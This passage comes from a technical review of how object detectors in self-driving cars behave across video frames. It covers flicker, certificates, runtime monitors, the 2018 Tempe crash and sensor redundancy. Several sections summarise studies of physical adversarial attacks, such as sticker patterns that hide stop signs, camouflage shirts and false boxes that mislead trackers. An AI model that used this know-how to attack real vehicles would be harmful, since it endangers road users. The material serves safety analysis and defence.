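If the two frames are a tenth of a second apart, the 30-centimetre slide looks like movement at 3 metres per second. Wang and colleagues show a case in which boxes that shook from frame to frame around a stationary vehicle led to a prediction that the vehicle would merge into traffic.

On 202 driving sequences from the public Waymo dataset, the detectors' average stability index ranged from 80.5 to 84.9 out of 100 for vehicles, 62.0 to 74.7 for pedestrians and 66.1 to 76.5 for cyclists. Wang and colleagues' figures for vehicles suggest that more accurate lidar detectors are usually more stable, although they conclude that stability has no evident correlation with accuracy. The correlation is 0.83 across all 11 detectors and 0.96 without TransFusion, the only one that also uses camera images. TransFusion was the most accurate detector but only the seventh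 most stable, so its accuracy was a poor guide to its stability.

In poor conditions, flicker may be a bigger problem than drift. *AegisBench* (2026) reports tests of YOLOv11 on aerial photographs of people, with artificial darkening, blur and other damage. As the damage increased, the share of people detected fell from 89% to zero, while the position stability of the remaining boxes stayed at or above 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tests used altered copies of single images, and the stability score covers only people the detector still found, who were probably the easiest to see.

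Misses also seem to cluster. *Following the Flow* (2026) measures the longest unbroken detection and the longest run of misses for small objects filmed with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. Existing detectors often found an object in short bursts, with few detections in between. Clustering makes a given miss rate more dangerous, although results from event cameras may not carry over to ordinary video.

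There is less evidence on class switching. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that labelled a test car correctly in 99.6% of frames over 19 passes. It also labelled a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor as a pedestrian for most of the track, which is a persistent error rather than a switch between classes.

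### Training for consistency

Wang and colleagues also trained the CenterPoint detector to make similar errors on paired inputs. When both inputs were the same lidar frame, rotated, flipped or scaled differently, the stability index for vehicles rose from 80.5 to 85.4 and accuracy rose from 73.7% to 75.6%. Pairing frames up to 16 apart raised the index slightly more, to 86.0, but accuracy was lower, at 74.5%. Most of the improvement in stability therefore didn't require frames from different times. For pedestrians, pairing frames up to 16 apart reduced accuracy from 69.5% before the extra training to 67.8%.

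This kind of training could turn some brief errors into persistent ones, which are harder for a tracker to handle. The added penalty applies to differences between errors, so it is zero if the detector makes the same error in both frames, although the ordinary training penalty still discourages that error. The Stability Index would not reveal this problem, because consistent boxes score well whether or not they are correct.

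Another approach is to give the detector several frames at once. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), using three adjacent frames instead of one raised a small YOLO detector's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 79.7% to 84.1%. Stability may improve less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, four lidar frames raised CenterPoint's stability index only from 80.5 to 81.7. A multi-frame detector is also harder to verify, because noise can affect every input frame and one bad frame can affect several outputs.

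Engineers can also smooth the output. *Albireo* fills gaps of up to two frames with predicted boxes. Filling gaps of five or eight frames lowered accuracy, because boxes stayed after their objects had gone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign system that takes a vote over the last five classified frames, then locks the winning label until enough contrary evidence builds up. This suppresses brief label changes, but it also makes a wrong label last longer if it wins the vote.

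### Does a certificate cover the next frame?

Liu and colleagues' certificates for full-sized YOLO detectors allow each pixel to change by up to one or two brightness levels out of 255. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the pixels along it change by all 255 levels. Real edges are usually softer, but if brightness rises from 50 to 200 over five pixels, a one-pixel movement still changes each of them by 30 levels, which is 15 times the larger limit.

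The stopped vehicle 80 metres ahead moves more slowly in the image. If it is 30 pixels wide, it grows by a quarter of a pixel as the car advances 67 centimetres, so each side moves by about an eighth of a pixel. Pixels on the soft edge change by about 4 levels and those on the sharp edge by about 32. Even with a steady camera and no noise, the next frame is outside the certified set, because it takes only one pixel changing by more than the limit to put it there. Nearer objects move more, and vibration moves the whole image.

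Brückner and colleagues' proofs for much larger brightness changes do not solve this, because they cover only images in which every pixel changes by the same amount. They therefore exclude images in which an edge has moved, however large the allowed brightness change.

Shankar and colleagues' results suggest that training a classifier to resist small pixel changes only slightly improves its stability across neighbouring frames. A classifier trained this way lost 13.5 points of accuracy on the worst similar frame, compared with 15.0 for an ordinary one, and its accuracy on the original frames was much lower (54.3% instead of 67.5%).

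An engineer can easily check small movements by running the detector on every shifted image, since shifts of up to 15 whole pixels in two directions produce only 256 images. When Manfredi and Wang did this for 100 photographs, the gap between RetinaNet's best and worst results grew to 21.5 points. But an approaching vehicle also gets larger, turns and uncovers new background, and shifting an image doesn't reproduce those changes.

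### Certifying every frame

Per-image guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole sequence if a verifier certifies every frame. Suppose it proves for each frame that the detector reports the vehicle with the right class and an IoU of at least τ under any permitted noise. The tracker then receives a box for the vehicle in every frame, as long as the noise stays within the limit.

The IoU also limits how far the box can be from the true position. For an object of width w, the largest possible horizontal error in the centre is

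w × (1 − τ) / (2τ).

The error in the position of the box's centre is largest when one side of the box is in the right place and the other is too far out. For a vehicle 100 pixels wide, this error can reach 50 pixels with an IoU threshold of τ = 0.5, but only 5.6 pixels with τ = 0.9.

The first of these bounds is too loose for tracking. One frame's box could cover the left half of the vehicle and the next frame's box the right half. Both have an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, but they do not overlap, so a tracker that matches boxes by IoU could treat them as different objects. If the true box stays still, two certified boxes have an IoU with each other of at least 2τ − 1, which is 0 for τ = 0.5 and 0.8 for τ = 0.9. The requirement of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues used can therefore guarantee that the vehicle is detected in each frame, but not that a tracker will match those detections to each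 other.

Statistical certificates combine differently, because their probabilities multiply when the noise is independent from frame to frame. Suppose each of 70 frames has a valid certificate that the detector finds the vehicle in at least 98% of noisy copies of the frame. With independent noise, the guaranteed chance of detecting the vehicle in all 70 frames is only 24%, but the chance of missing it in all of any nine given frames is below one in 10¹⁵. A tracker that tolerates eight consecutive misses therefore makes these certificates much more useful. Independence is a reasonable assumption for electronic noise in the sensor but not for dirt on the lens.

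Verifying every frame takes a lot of computation. Brückner and colleagues' verifier took an average of 191 seconds per image to check the larger YOLOv3 against a small change in brightness. At that speed, 70 frames would take 3.7 hours, and an hour of video at 30 frames per second would take about eight months on one computer. Liu and colleagues' method would need to run the detector 2.6 million times for one object in 70 frames. Either calculation would apply only to the recorded drive.

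More computing power would not let the verifier certify frames that the detector already gets wrong. The original image is one of the permitted images, so if the detector misses the vehicle there, the property is false and the frame is the counterexample. In the sequence that matters most, where the detector never finds the vehicle, the verifier cannot certify any frame.

### Checking consistency during operation

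A monitor can check for inconsistent output while the system runs, without knowing the right answer. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) does this with short programs called assertions. One assertion gives each object an identifier and allows it to appear or disappear at most once within T seconds, so it reports flicker if a car disappears and returns within that time. A similar assertion reports objects that appear only briefly, and others can check whether an object's class changes.

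Kang and colleagues tested the assertions on night-time street video with an SSD detector. They checked 50 randomly chosen alarms of each type and found detector errors in 96% of the flicker alarms and 88% of the alarms for brief appearances. Some errors involved boxes with very high confidence scores, which a monitor that flags only low confidence would have missed. The researchers also filled in missing boxes from neighbouring frames and retrained the detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Its mean average precision rose from 34.4% to 49.9% without new human labels.

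These percentages measure how often an alarm was right, not how many errors the assertions missed. The rule can miss serious errors. It counts a disappearance as a single change, so the flicker alarm comes only when the object returns. With T set to one second, a gap of 70 frames at 30 frames per second never triggers the alarm, although that gap could cause the collision with the stopped vehicle. An object that the detector never finds has no identifier, so the rule cannot flag it. The check also needs closely spaced frames, and Kang and colleagues did not use it on nuScenes because they had only two frames per second.

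*PTC-IoU* (2026) proposes a continuous score with the same limitation. It pairs overlapping boxes of the same class in two successive frames and calculates

persistence = C / (S₁ + S₂ − C),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of all confidence scores in each frame, and C is the sum of the lower score in each pair. Suppose the detector reports one car with a score of 0.9 in both frames and a second car with a score of 0.6 in the first frame only. The persistence is 0.9 / (1.5 + 0.9 − 0.9) = 0.6. If the detector misses the second car in both frames, the persistence rises to 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, a perfect score for a worse result.

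Measures of label stability have the same problem. *A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (2026) defines stability as 1 minus the number of label changes divided by the length of the track, so an apple given the same wrong label in every frame scores 1. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) acknowledges that a model can score well on its measures by repeating the same wrong label.

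Some monitors examine the network's internal signals instead of its boxes, so they could in principle notice a persistent miss. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained one on short sequences of lidar frames from nuScenes. When set to catch 95% of the cases with missed objects, it also raised a false alarm in 75.9% of the cases without any. A single-frame version raised false alarms in 81.8% of those cases, so using several frames helped, but a car still could not slow down for that many false alarms.

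A second sensor gives a more direct check because it may detect an object that the first keeps missing. Kang and colleagues also compared boxes from a camera with boxes from lidar. At least one of the two detectors was wrong in 98% of the disagreements they sampled.

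## Does failure on single frames predict failure of the system?

The share of frames in which a detector fails is a poor guide to what the vehicle will do. In one set of simulated drives, published attacks made detectors miss a stop sign at average rates of up to 71%, but the car still stopped every time. In other tests, detector errors in about three frames caused tracking errors that could last two seconds. The outcome depends more on the timing and type of detector errors than on their number.

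Most of this evidence comes from deliberate attacks, such as patterned stickers that make a detector miss a sign. Ordinary failures are hard to study because they are rare and irregular, whereas researchers can use an attack to produce an error on demand and follow it through the later stages. The results show how a given error affects a system, but not how often that error occurs in normal driving.

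### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector. They printed the altered stop signs at full size, filmed them from the road from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). In every frame, the simulation kept or dropped the detection at random, using the rate measured for that distance. The rest of the simulated driving system consisted of a tracker with a Kalman filter, a planner from Apollo and a conventional controller.

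The attacks succeeded against the detectors at rates of 5.2% to 71.2%, averaging about 45%, but none of them made the car run the stop sign. The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres away, far too often for the track to expire.

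The highest success rate, 71.2%, also overstates the effect of the stickers. It is an average over the nine distance ranges, and the detector in that test, YOLOv2, could not find even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

The absence of violations also calls for some caution. The simulation drew each miss independently, which probably understates how often the detector misses the sign several frames in a row. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the car covers the stretch from 20 to 15 metres in about seven frames. If the detector misses the sign in 9.6% of frames independently, the chance of six misses in a row is less than one in a million. If it instead missed the sign throughout this stretch on 9.6% of approaches, a tracker with a reserved age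 of R = 6 could lose the sign almost one time in ten. The simulation also had only ten runs for each attack and speed, and a true violation rate of 26% would still produce ten runs without a violation about 5% of the time.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Stopping from 30 mph in 15 metres takes hard braking, at about 6 metres per second squared. Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated one attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared. The car then ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. With hard braking, the same attack caused no violations under any of the tracker settings. At 35 mph, a car needs about 36 metres to stop with the gentler braking and 20 with hard braking, so the gently braking car has to detect the sign while it is still small in the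 image. Between 30 and 35 metres, YOLOv5 detected the unaltered sign in 52.3% of frames and the altered one in only 3.9%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances that matter for the car's decision. The average violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points, although the detectors' overall miss rates rose much less. At 25 mph, an original attack with a success rate of 71.2% against YOLOv2 caused no violations, while a redesigned attack with a success rate of 70.4% against YOLOv3 caused violations in 40% of runs. The two tests used different detectors, but nobody could have predicted the difference in violations from the success rates alone.

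Pedestrians fared worse than stop signs. The researchers tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, without redesigning it for the whole system. These are the shares of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian:

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 80% | 60% |

Within each column, the detector and its miss rate at each distance stay the same, and only the car's speed changes. With the same per-frame results from YOLOv5, the car therefore collides in anywhere from none to most of the runs, depending on its speed. The table doesn't include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern.

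### Cars that remember a sign

Some production cars keep a detection for much longer than a tracker does. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States, which it does not name. The researchers tried three published methods of hiding a sign with stickers, designed on either of two detectors, on the stop and speed-limit signs that each car could read. They drove each of the 30 combinations three times. The car displayed the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations and failed every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that their inventors had reported on detectors other than the ones used to design the stickers.

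To find out why, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and dropped it only once they had passed its position. A tracker usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars keep a sign for as long as it is relevant, which the researchers call spatial memorisation.

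Such a memory makes a sign harder to hide, because a single short period of successful detection is enough for the car to store it. Suppose the approach consists of m intervals, each just long enough for the system to memorise a sign, and an attack has a chance x of succeeding in each interval. If the intervals are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ,

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

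With x = 50% and m = 5, the chance of hiding a real sign is 3%, and the chance of creating a false one is 97%. The memory that protects the car against missing signs makes it more vulnerable to false detections, since even a brief one can stay in memory until the car has passed the sign's supposed position.

The researchers applied these formulas to attacks they had measured on ordinary detectors. One hiding attack had an average per-frame success rate of 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a system with memory was only 6.6%. In another case, one team had published both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. The hiding attack was more successful on single frames, but against a system with memory its estimated success rate was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the false-sign attack.

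These estimates are probably too extreme in both directions. Stickers that work at 20 metres are likely to also work at 18 metres, so the intervals are not independent. If the outcome were the same in every interval, both chances would equal x. The tests on real cars covered only hidden signs, so the figures for false signs are calculations.

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance either. No attack worked on the one car that did not store stop signs in memory, and both successful attacks were on a car that did. The stickers may have worked badly on detectors they were not designed for. The low test speed also gave the detectors far more chances to find the sign. The researchers drove at 5 mph, so a 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds, compared with 3 seconds at 35 mph.

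This kind of memory makes a guarantee that the detector will find real signs much easier to use. The proof only has to cover the short series of frames that the system needs to memorise a sign, because the car will then know about the sign even if the detector misses it in every later frame. A guarantee against false signs, however, would have to cover the whole approach.

### How three wrong frames can mislead a tracker

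A tracker can bridge a few missing boxes, but a misplaced box can do more harm than a missing one. Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 clips of real driving, using YOLOv3 and a tracker with a Kalman filter. False boxes made a parked car seem to move into the road in some clips and a car ahead seem to leave the road in others. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the object's box no longer matched any existing track once the detector was working normally again.

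The attack needed errors in only two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only removed the object's box. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how the filter was set.

The reason is that a tracker uses a box to update an object's velocity as well as its position. Take the earlier Kalman filter, with a gain of 0.5 for position and 0.125 for velocity, and a car 100 pixels wide. If the detector misses the car in one frame, the filter keeps its old velocity, and the next prediction is still about right. Suppose instead that the detector reports a box of the same size 24 pixels too far to the right. The box has an IoU of 0.61 with the predicted one, so the tracker accepts the match. The filter moves its estimate 12 pixels to the right and adds 3 pixels per frame to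 the velocity. If the detector finds the car again in the next frame, the filter soon corrects the error. But if the detector misses the car for the next 20 frames, the track ends up 72 pixels from the car, with an IoU of 0.16.

The misplaced box would pass a single-image check that required an IoU of at least 0.5. A verifier could therefore report the frame as robust even though the box caused the tracker to estimate the wrong velocity.

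Once the real object no longer matches its old track, R = 60 lets the phantom continue for two seconds, and H = 6 keeps the real object out of the tracker's output for 0.2 seconds. With these settings the phantom seems the bigger problem, because a car could easily brake for a phantom that stays in its lane for two seconds. Jia and colleagues did not simulate the car's response.

They also argue that removing an object's box is almost useless against a tracker with R = 60, because even a success rate of 98% per frame isn't enough. This is true if the attack has to work reliably. If frames are independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, and a 95% chance would require a success rate of 99.9% per frame. But a 30% chance that the attack succeeds is too high for a car. If the attack continued, it would take an average of 118 frames, or about four seconds, to cause 60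 misses in a row.

The argument also depends on R being high, and real systems often set it lower. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier attack that succeeded in 72% of frames in a road test. With R = 5, which they also tested, a 72% success rate gives a 19% chance of losing the track in any given five frames, and the first run of five successful frames would take about 15 frames on average. The attack could therefore defeat a tracker with R = 5 in about half a second, while a tracker with R = 60 would almost certainly survive it.

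### Can attackers produce the wrong boxes?

The success rate of nearly 100% measures how the tracker responds to badly placed boxes. It is weaker evidence of how easily an attacker can make a detector produce them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *ControlLoc* that the false boxes in the 2019 evaluation were positioned by hand. When they reproduced the original method for generating the attack images, it succeeded in only 20.7% of digital tests and in none of their physical ones.

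Ma and colleagues then developed their own method, which assumes detailed knowledge of the detector. It succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests and 79% of tests with a real vehicle. When they ran Apollo in a driving simulator, attacks designed to hide an obstacle caused collisions in 72.5% of runs, and attacks designed to create a false obstacle caused unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%. The weakness Jia and colleagues described is therefore real, although their method could not exploit it in the physical world.

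In *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), Wu, Chan and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise a tracker, which seems to contradict Jia and colleagues' claim. They combined YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four trackers, including SORT, and altered 300 consecutive frames on each of seven simulated maps. Their main measure was HOTA, which combines detection accuracy with how consistently the tracker keeps each object's identity. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%.

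The two findings are compatible because the errors were different. Jia and colleagues compared ways to mislead a tracker with a few bad frames, while Wu and colleagues flooded one with false boxes for hundreds of frames. Another of Wu and colleagues' measures, 100% minus the number of errors per real object, fell as low as −773%, or almost nine errors for every real object. The tracker was largely unaffected in the first frames of a sequence, before many false boxes had appeared.

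This study also does not measure the car's behaviour, and poor tracking scores may exaggerate the danger. When the researchers used one fixed pattern for all frames, YOLOv3 labelled most of the false boxes "bird" and YOLOv4 labelled most of them "chair". A driving system that tracks only vehicles would discard many of these boxes.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how changes of class can cause a system to fail even though it has detected the object. On the night of 18 March, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

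| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
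| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the object's classification changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The system then had no record of the pedestrian's movement across the road and usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to use her recent positions, its prediction was still wrong because it expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane. A steady but wrong label might therefore not have saved her. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from the observed motion of an object it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

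The car had room to stop for much of this time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of collision, and it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within Uber's limits for automatic braking. The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres.

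The crash had other causes besides the misclassifications. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and the car's operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that when Uber ran a newer version in simulation on the recorded sensor data, the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. However, the newer version also classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped by itself.

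Wrong labels on lidar detections caused most of the errors in Tempe, but a camera system could fail in the same way. In Elboher and colleagues' terms, every frame contained a misclassification, but possibly none contained a misdetection. A proof that some box always covers the object would not have ruled out this failure. Testing single frames would not have shown that switching between wrong classes was worse than keeping one, because the extra harm came from what the software did between frames.

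### Which errors change what the car does?

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights and, like Piazzoni and colleagues, put errors directly into the list of objects. They compared 9,661 runs with errors to 8,695 without. Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, delayed information and errors in an object's direction all significantly increased the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions.

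Small position errors can still matter a good deal in other situations. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies what happens when cars share what their sensors detect and one of them sends false data. With the position error limited to half a metre, the attack made the receiving car brake unnecessarily on 9 of 12 simulated roads. In another scenario, a stopped vehicle was slightly blocking the lane. The attack shifted its perceived position out of the receiving car's path, and the car hit the vehicle. If a box around a car 1.8 metres wide moves half a metre to the side, its IoU with the original box, seen from above, is still 0.57. An error that would pass the usual threshold of 0.5 can therefore determine whether the planner treats its lane as clear.

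Position errors are especially misleading when they change smoothly, because a tracker may reject a box that jumps but is unlikely to reject one that moves as a vehicle would. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle that shifts the detected box as the viewing angle changes, so that the errors look like real motion. In a case study, the shifts passed through the tracker and caused unnecessary braking.

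A good average score can also hide a single critical error. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car that approaches a junction and fails to detect a vehicle about to hit it from the left. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects. A separate safety score for the undetected vehicle falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles get closer. This is a chosen example, and *EPSM* also reports that accuracy and safety are strongly correlated in most scenarios. Per-frame accuracy may therefore be useful for comparing detectors in ordinary traffic, even though it can completely fail to reflect a rare error that leads to a crash.

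Engineers can test whether a score predicts crashes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* points out that a planner has a chance to recover from an error in a closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what it sees next, but not when boxes are compared with annotations on recorded data. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses such a simulation to compare its own score for predicted boxes with the car's collision rate. An engineer could check a per-frame robustness score the same way, but the result would apply only to the planner, speeds and braking used in the simulation.

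## When does combining sensors make up for a detector's errors?

A second sensor makes up for a detector's error if it measures the object correctly, the fusion step gives its data enough weight, and the cause of the first error did not also affect the second sensor. Common causes matter even when they are rare. For example, a system might have three sensors that each miss an object once in a thousand times, and require two of them to agree. If 1% of the misses have a cause common to all three sensors, the system misses the object about four times as often as it would if the errors were independent.

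### Where the sensors' data come together

In the most tightly coupled design, one network processes both the camera image and the lidar points. A common version turns each into features on a bird's-eye-view map of the road, merges the two maps and predicts boxes from the result. The camera part outputs no boxes, so a verifier cannot prove that the camera alone finds the vehicle. It can only prove that the camera's features stay within certain ranges, and then calculate what the rest of the network can output for those ranges and given lidar data.

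Other systems have a separate detector for each sensor and combine their detections. The value of a proof about the camera detector then depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a verifier has proved that the camera detector finds the stopped vehicle in every permitted image. If the system accepts any object that at least one sensor reports, the vehicle is certain to be on the final list. If all the sensors must agree, the proof no longer guarantees this, because a miss by the radar is enough to remove the vehicle. A proof that the camera detector produces no false alarms carries over to the final list if all the sensors must agree, but not if one sensor's report is enough, because the radar could still produce a false alarm.

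A system can also run a tracker for each sensor and merge the tracks. A single missed frame usually leaves the camera's track in place, so it may never affect the fusion step, but position errors do affect the fused position. Fusion typically weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the camera's typical error is 8 metres in distance and 0.2 metres sideways, and the radar's is 1 metre in both directions. If the camera's distance is wrong by 4 metres, the fused distance changes by only 6 centimetres. If its sideways position is wrong by half a metre, the fused position changes by 48 centimetres, which could be enough to make a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the car's path. Proving a limit on the camera's sideways error is therefore still useful after fusion, while proving a limit on its distance error adds almost nothing.

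### Networks that take several past frames

Some networks combine data from different times as well as different sensors. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, describe one from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It takes 32 images from different cameras and times and outputs the position, velocity, size and type of each object. The network calculates the velocity, which a tracker normally estimates, together with the box, so detection and tracking are not separate steps.

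A single-image property does not describe a network that always processes several frames together. A verifier could vary one frame and hold the others fixed, but if noise affects all of them, the number of pixel values that can vary grows with the number of frames.

The network also has no explicit hit count or reserved age. How quickly it reports a new object, and how long it keeps reporting a hidden one, depend on its training and may differ from scene to scene. An engineer can estimate how long it keeps reporting a hidden object by erasing the object from the last frame of a recording, then from the last two, and so on, until the network stops reporting it. If the network receives only a fixed number of past frames and has no other memory, that number is the upper limit.

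Timing errors can mislead such a network even when every image is good. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays among the software faults that corrupt data before fusion. Suppose the camera repeats an old image while the car approaches the stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second. The vehicle no longer grows in the image, so the network may estimate that the vehicle is driving ahead at the same speed as the car, even though each image would pass a check on its own.

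### How voting changes misses and false alarms

Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each miss an object with probability 0.001, and the system reports the object only if at least two of them detect it. If the misses are independent, the probability that the system misses the object is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects all three sensors at once. This cause alone adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 10 in a million, for a total of about 13.

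The common cause contributes as much as the independent misses when its share is three times the sensors' miss probability, a share of only 0.3% here. This threshold falls as the individual sensors improve.

The choice of rule also matters. If each sensor has a probability of 0.001 of producing a false alarm, the results per million decisions are:

| Sensors that must report the object | Misses, independent | Misses, 1% from a common cause | False alarms, independent |
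|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001 | 10 | 2,997 |
| At least two | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| All three | 2,997 | 2,977 | 0.001 |

Accepting a detection from any one of the three sensors almost eliminates independent misses but triples the false alarms of a single sensor. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) gives the same factor of three for unnecessary braking. Requiring all three sensors to agree has the opposite effect: it reduces false alarms but increases misses. No rule in the table brings misses below 10 in a million when the common cause is present, and a common cause of false alarms would set a similar lower limit on false alarms.

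Even if the camera were proved never to miss the object, the two-sensor rule would still miss it whenever the radar and lidar both did. With independent errors, misses would fall from 3 to 1 in a million. If the common cause still affected the radar and lidar, they would fall only from 13 to 11 in a million.

### Mobileye's case for redundancy

Developers value redundancy partly because it could make testing practical. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from Mobileye, sets a target of one accident caused by a sensing error or other failure per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of data, about as much as 3.3 million American drivers produce in a year. The paper instead proposes a majority vote among three subsystems, based on different technologies, that each decide whether the situation is dangerous.

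The proposal does not require complete independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems,

chance that both fail ≤ c × (chance that one fails) × (chance that the other fails),

where c is 1 for independent failures. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp². Adding the same bound for false alarms gives 6cp². With c = 1, each subsystem can therefore make one error of each kind in about 77,000 hours and still meet the target, so the paper estimates that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough instead of a billion.

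This estimate is very sensitive to misses with a common cause. If 1% of the misses at that error rate affected all the subsystems at once, these shared misses would occur about 130 times as often as the target allows. To stay within the target, no more than about one miss in 13,000 could have a common cause, even if nothing else went wrong.

The paper gives physical reasons to expect different sensors to share few errors. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss objects in fog, while lidar may report false ones when its light reflects off particles in the air. Because these are different kinds of error, they do not by themselves make both sensors miss the same object.

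Mobileye has since divided its system into a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says the company has built one development vehicle that can drive with only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* says that testing the subsystems separately can reduce the data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands. In its safety methodology, Mobileye describes the chance of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' chances of missing it. This formula holds only if the subsystems' misses are independent and the car responds even if only one subsystem reports the object. If each subsystem has a 0.001 probability of a miss and a 0.001 probability of a false alarm, such a car would miss one object in a million but have nearly twice as many false alarms as either subsystem alone.

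Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue against feeding all the sensors' data into one network. In their artificial example, three sensors err independently with probability ε, and one sensor's data are much harder to interpret than the others'. If engineers train a network for each sensor and take a vote, the error is proportional to ε². A single network trained on everything quickly learns from the easy sensors, then stays at an error of about ε for a long time because so few examples still require the difficult one. The example shows that joint training can waste a sensor, but not how often this happens with real cameras and lidar.

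A majority vote also does not work for positions, because three sensors may give three different answers. Mobileye's solution has a primary system that gives an answer, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback that the car uses if the guardian rejects it. For a yes-or-no decision, this is equivalent to a two-out-of-three vote (Mobileye, 2024). At least two of the three parts must fail before the car uses a wrong answer, so the error is again proportional to ε² if the failures are independent.

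### How would anyone show independence?

In a press article carried by MacSurfer, Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, praises Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubts the one about sensor failures. The article itself calls it a big leap from sensors having different weaknesses to their failures being completely independent. Mobileye's calculation allows some dependence through c, but it justifies using less test data only if someone shows that c is small.

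Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculated what dependence does to the amount of test data. For two subsystems that fail only when both are wrong, they give

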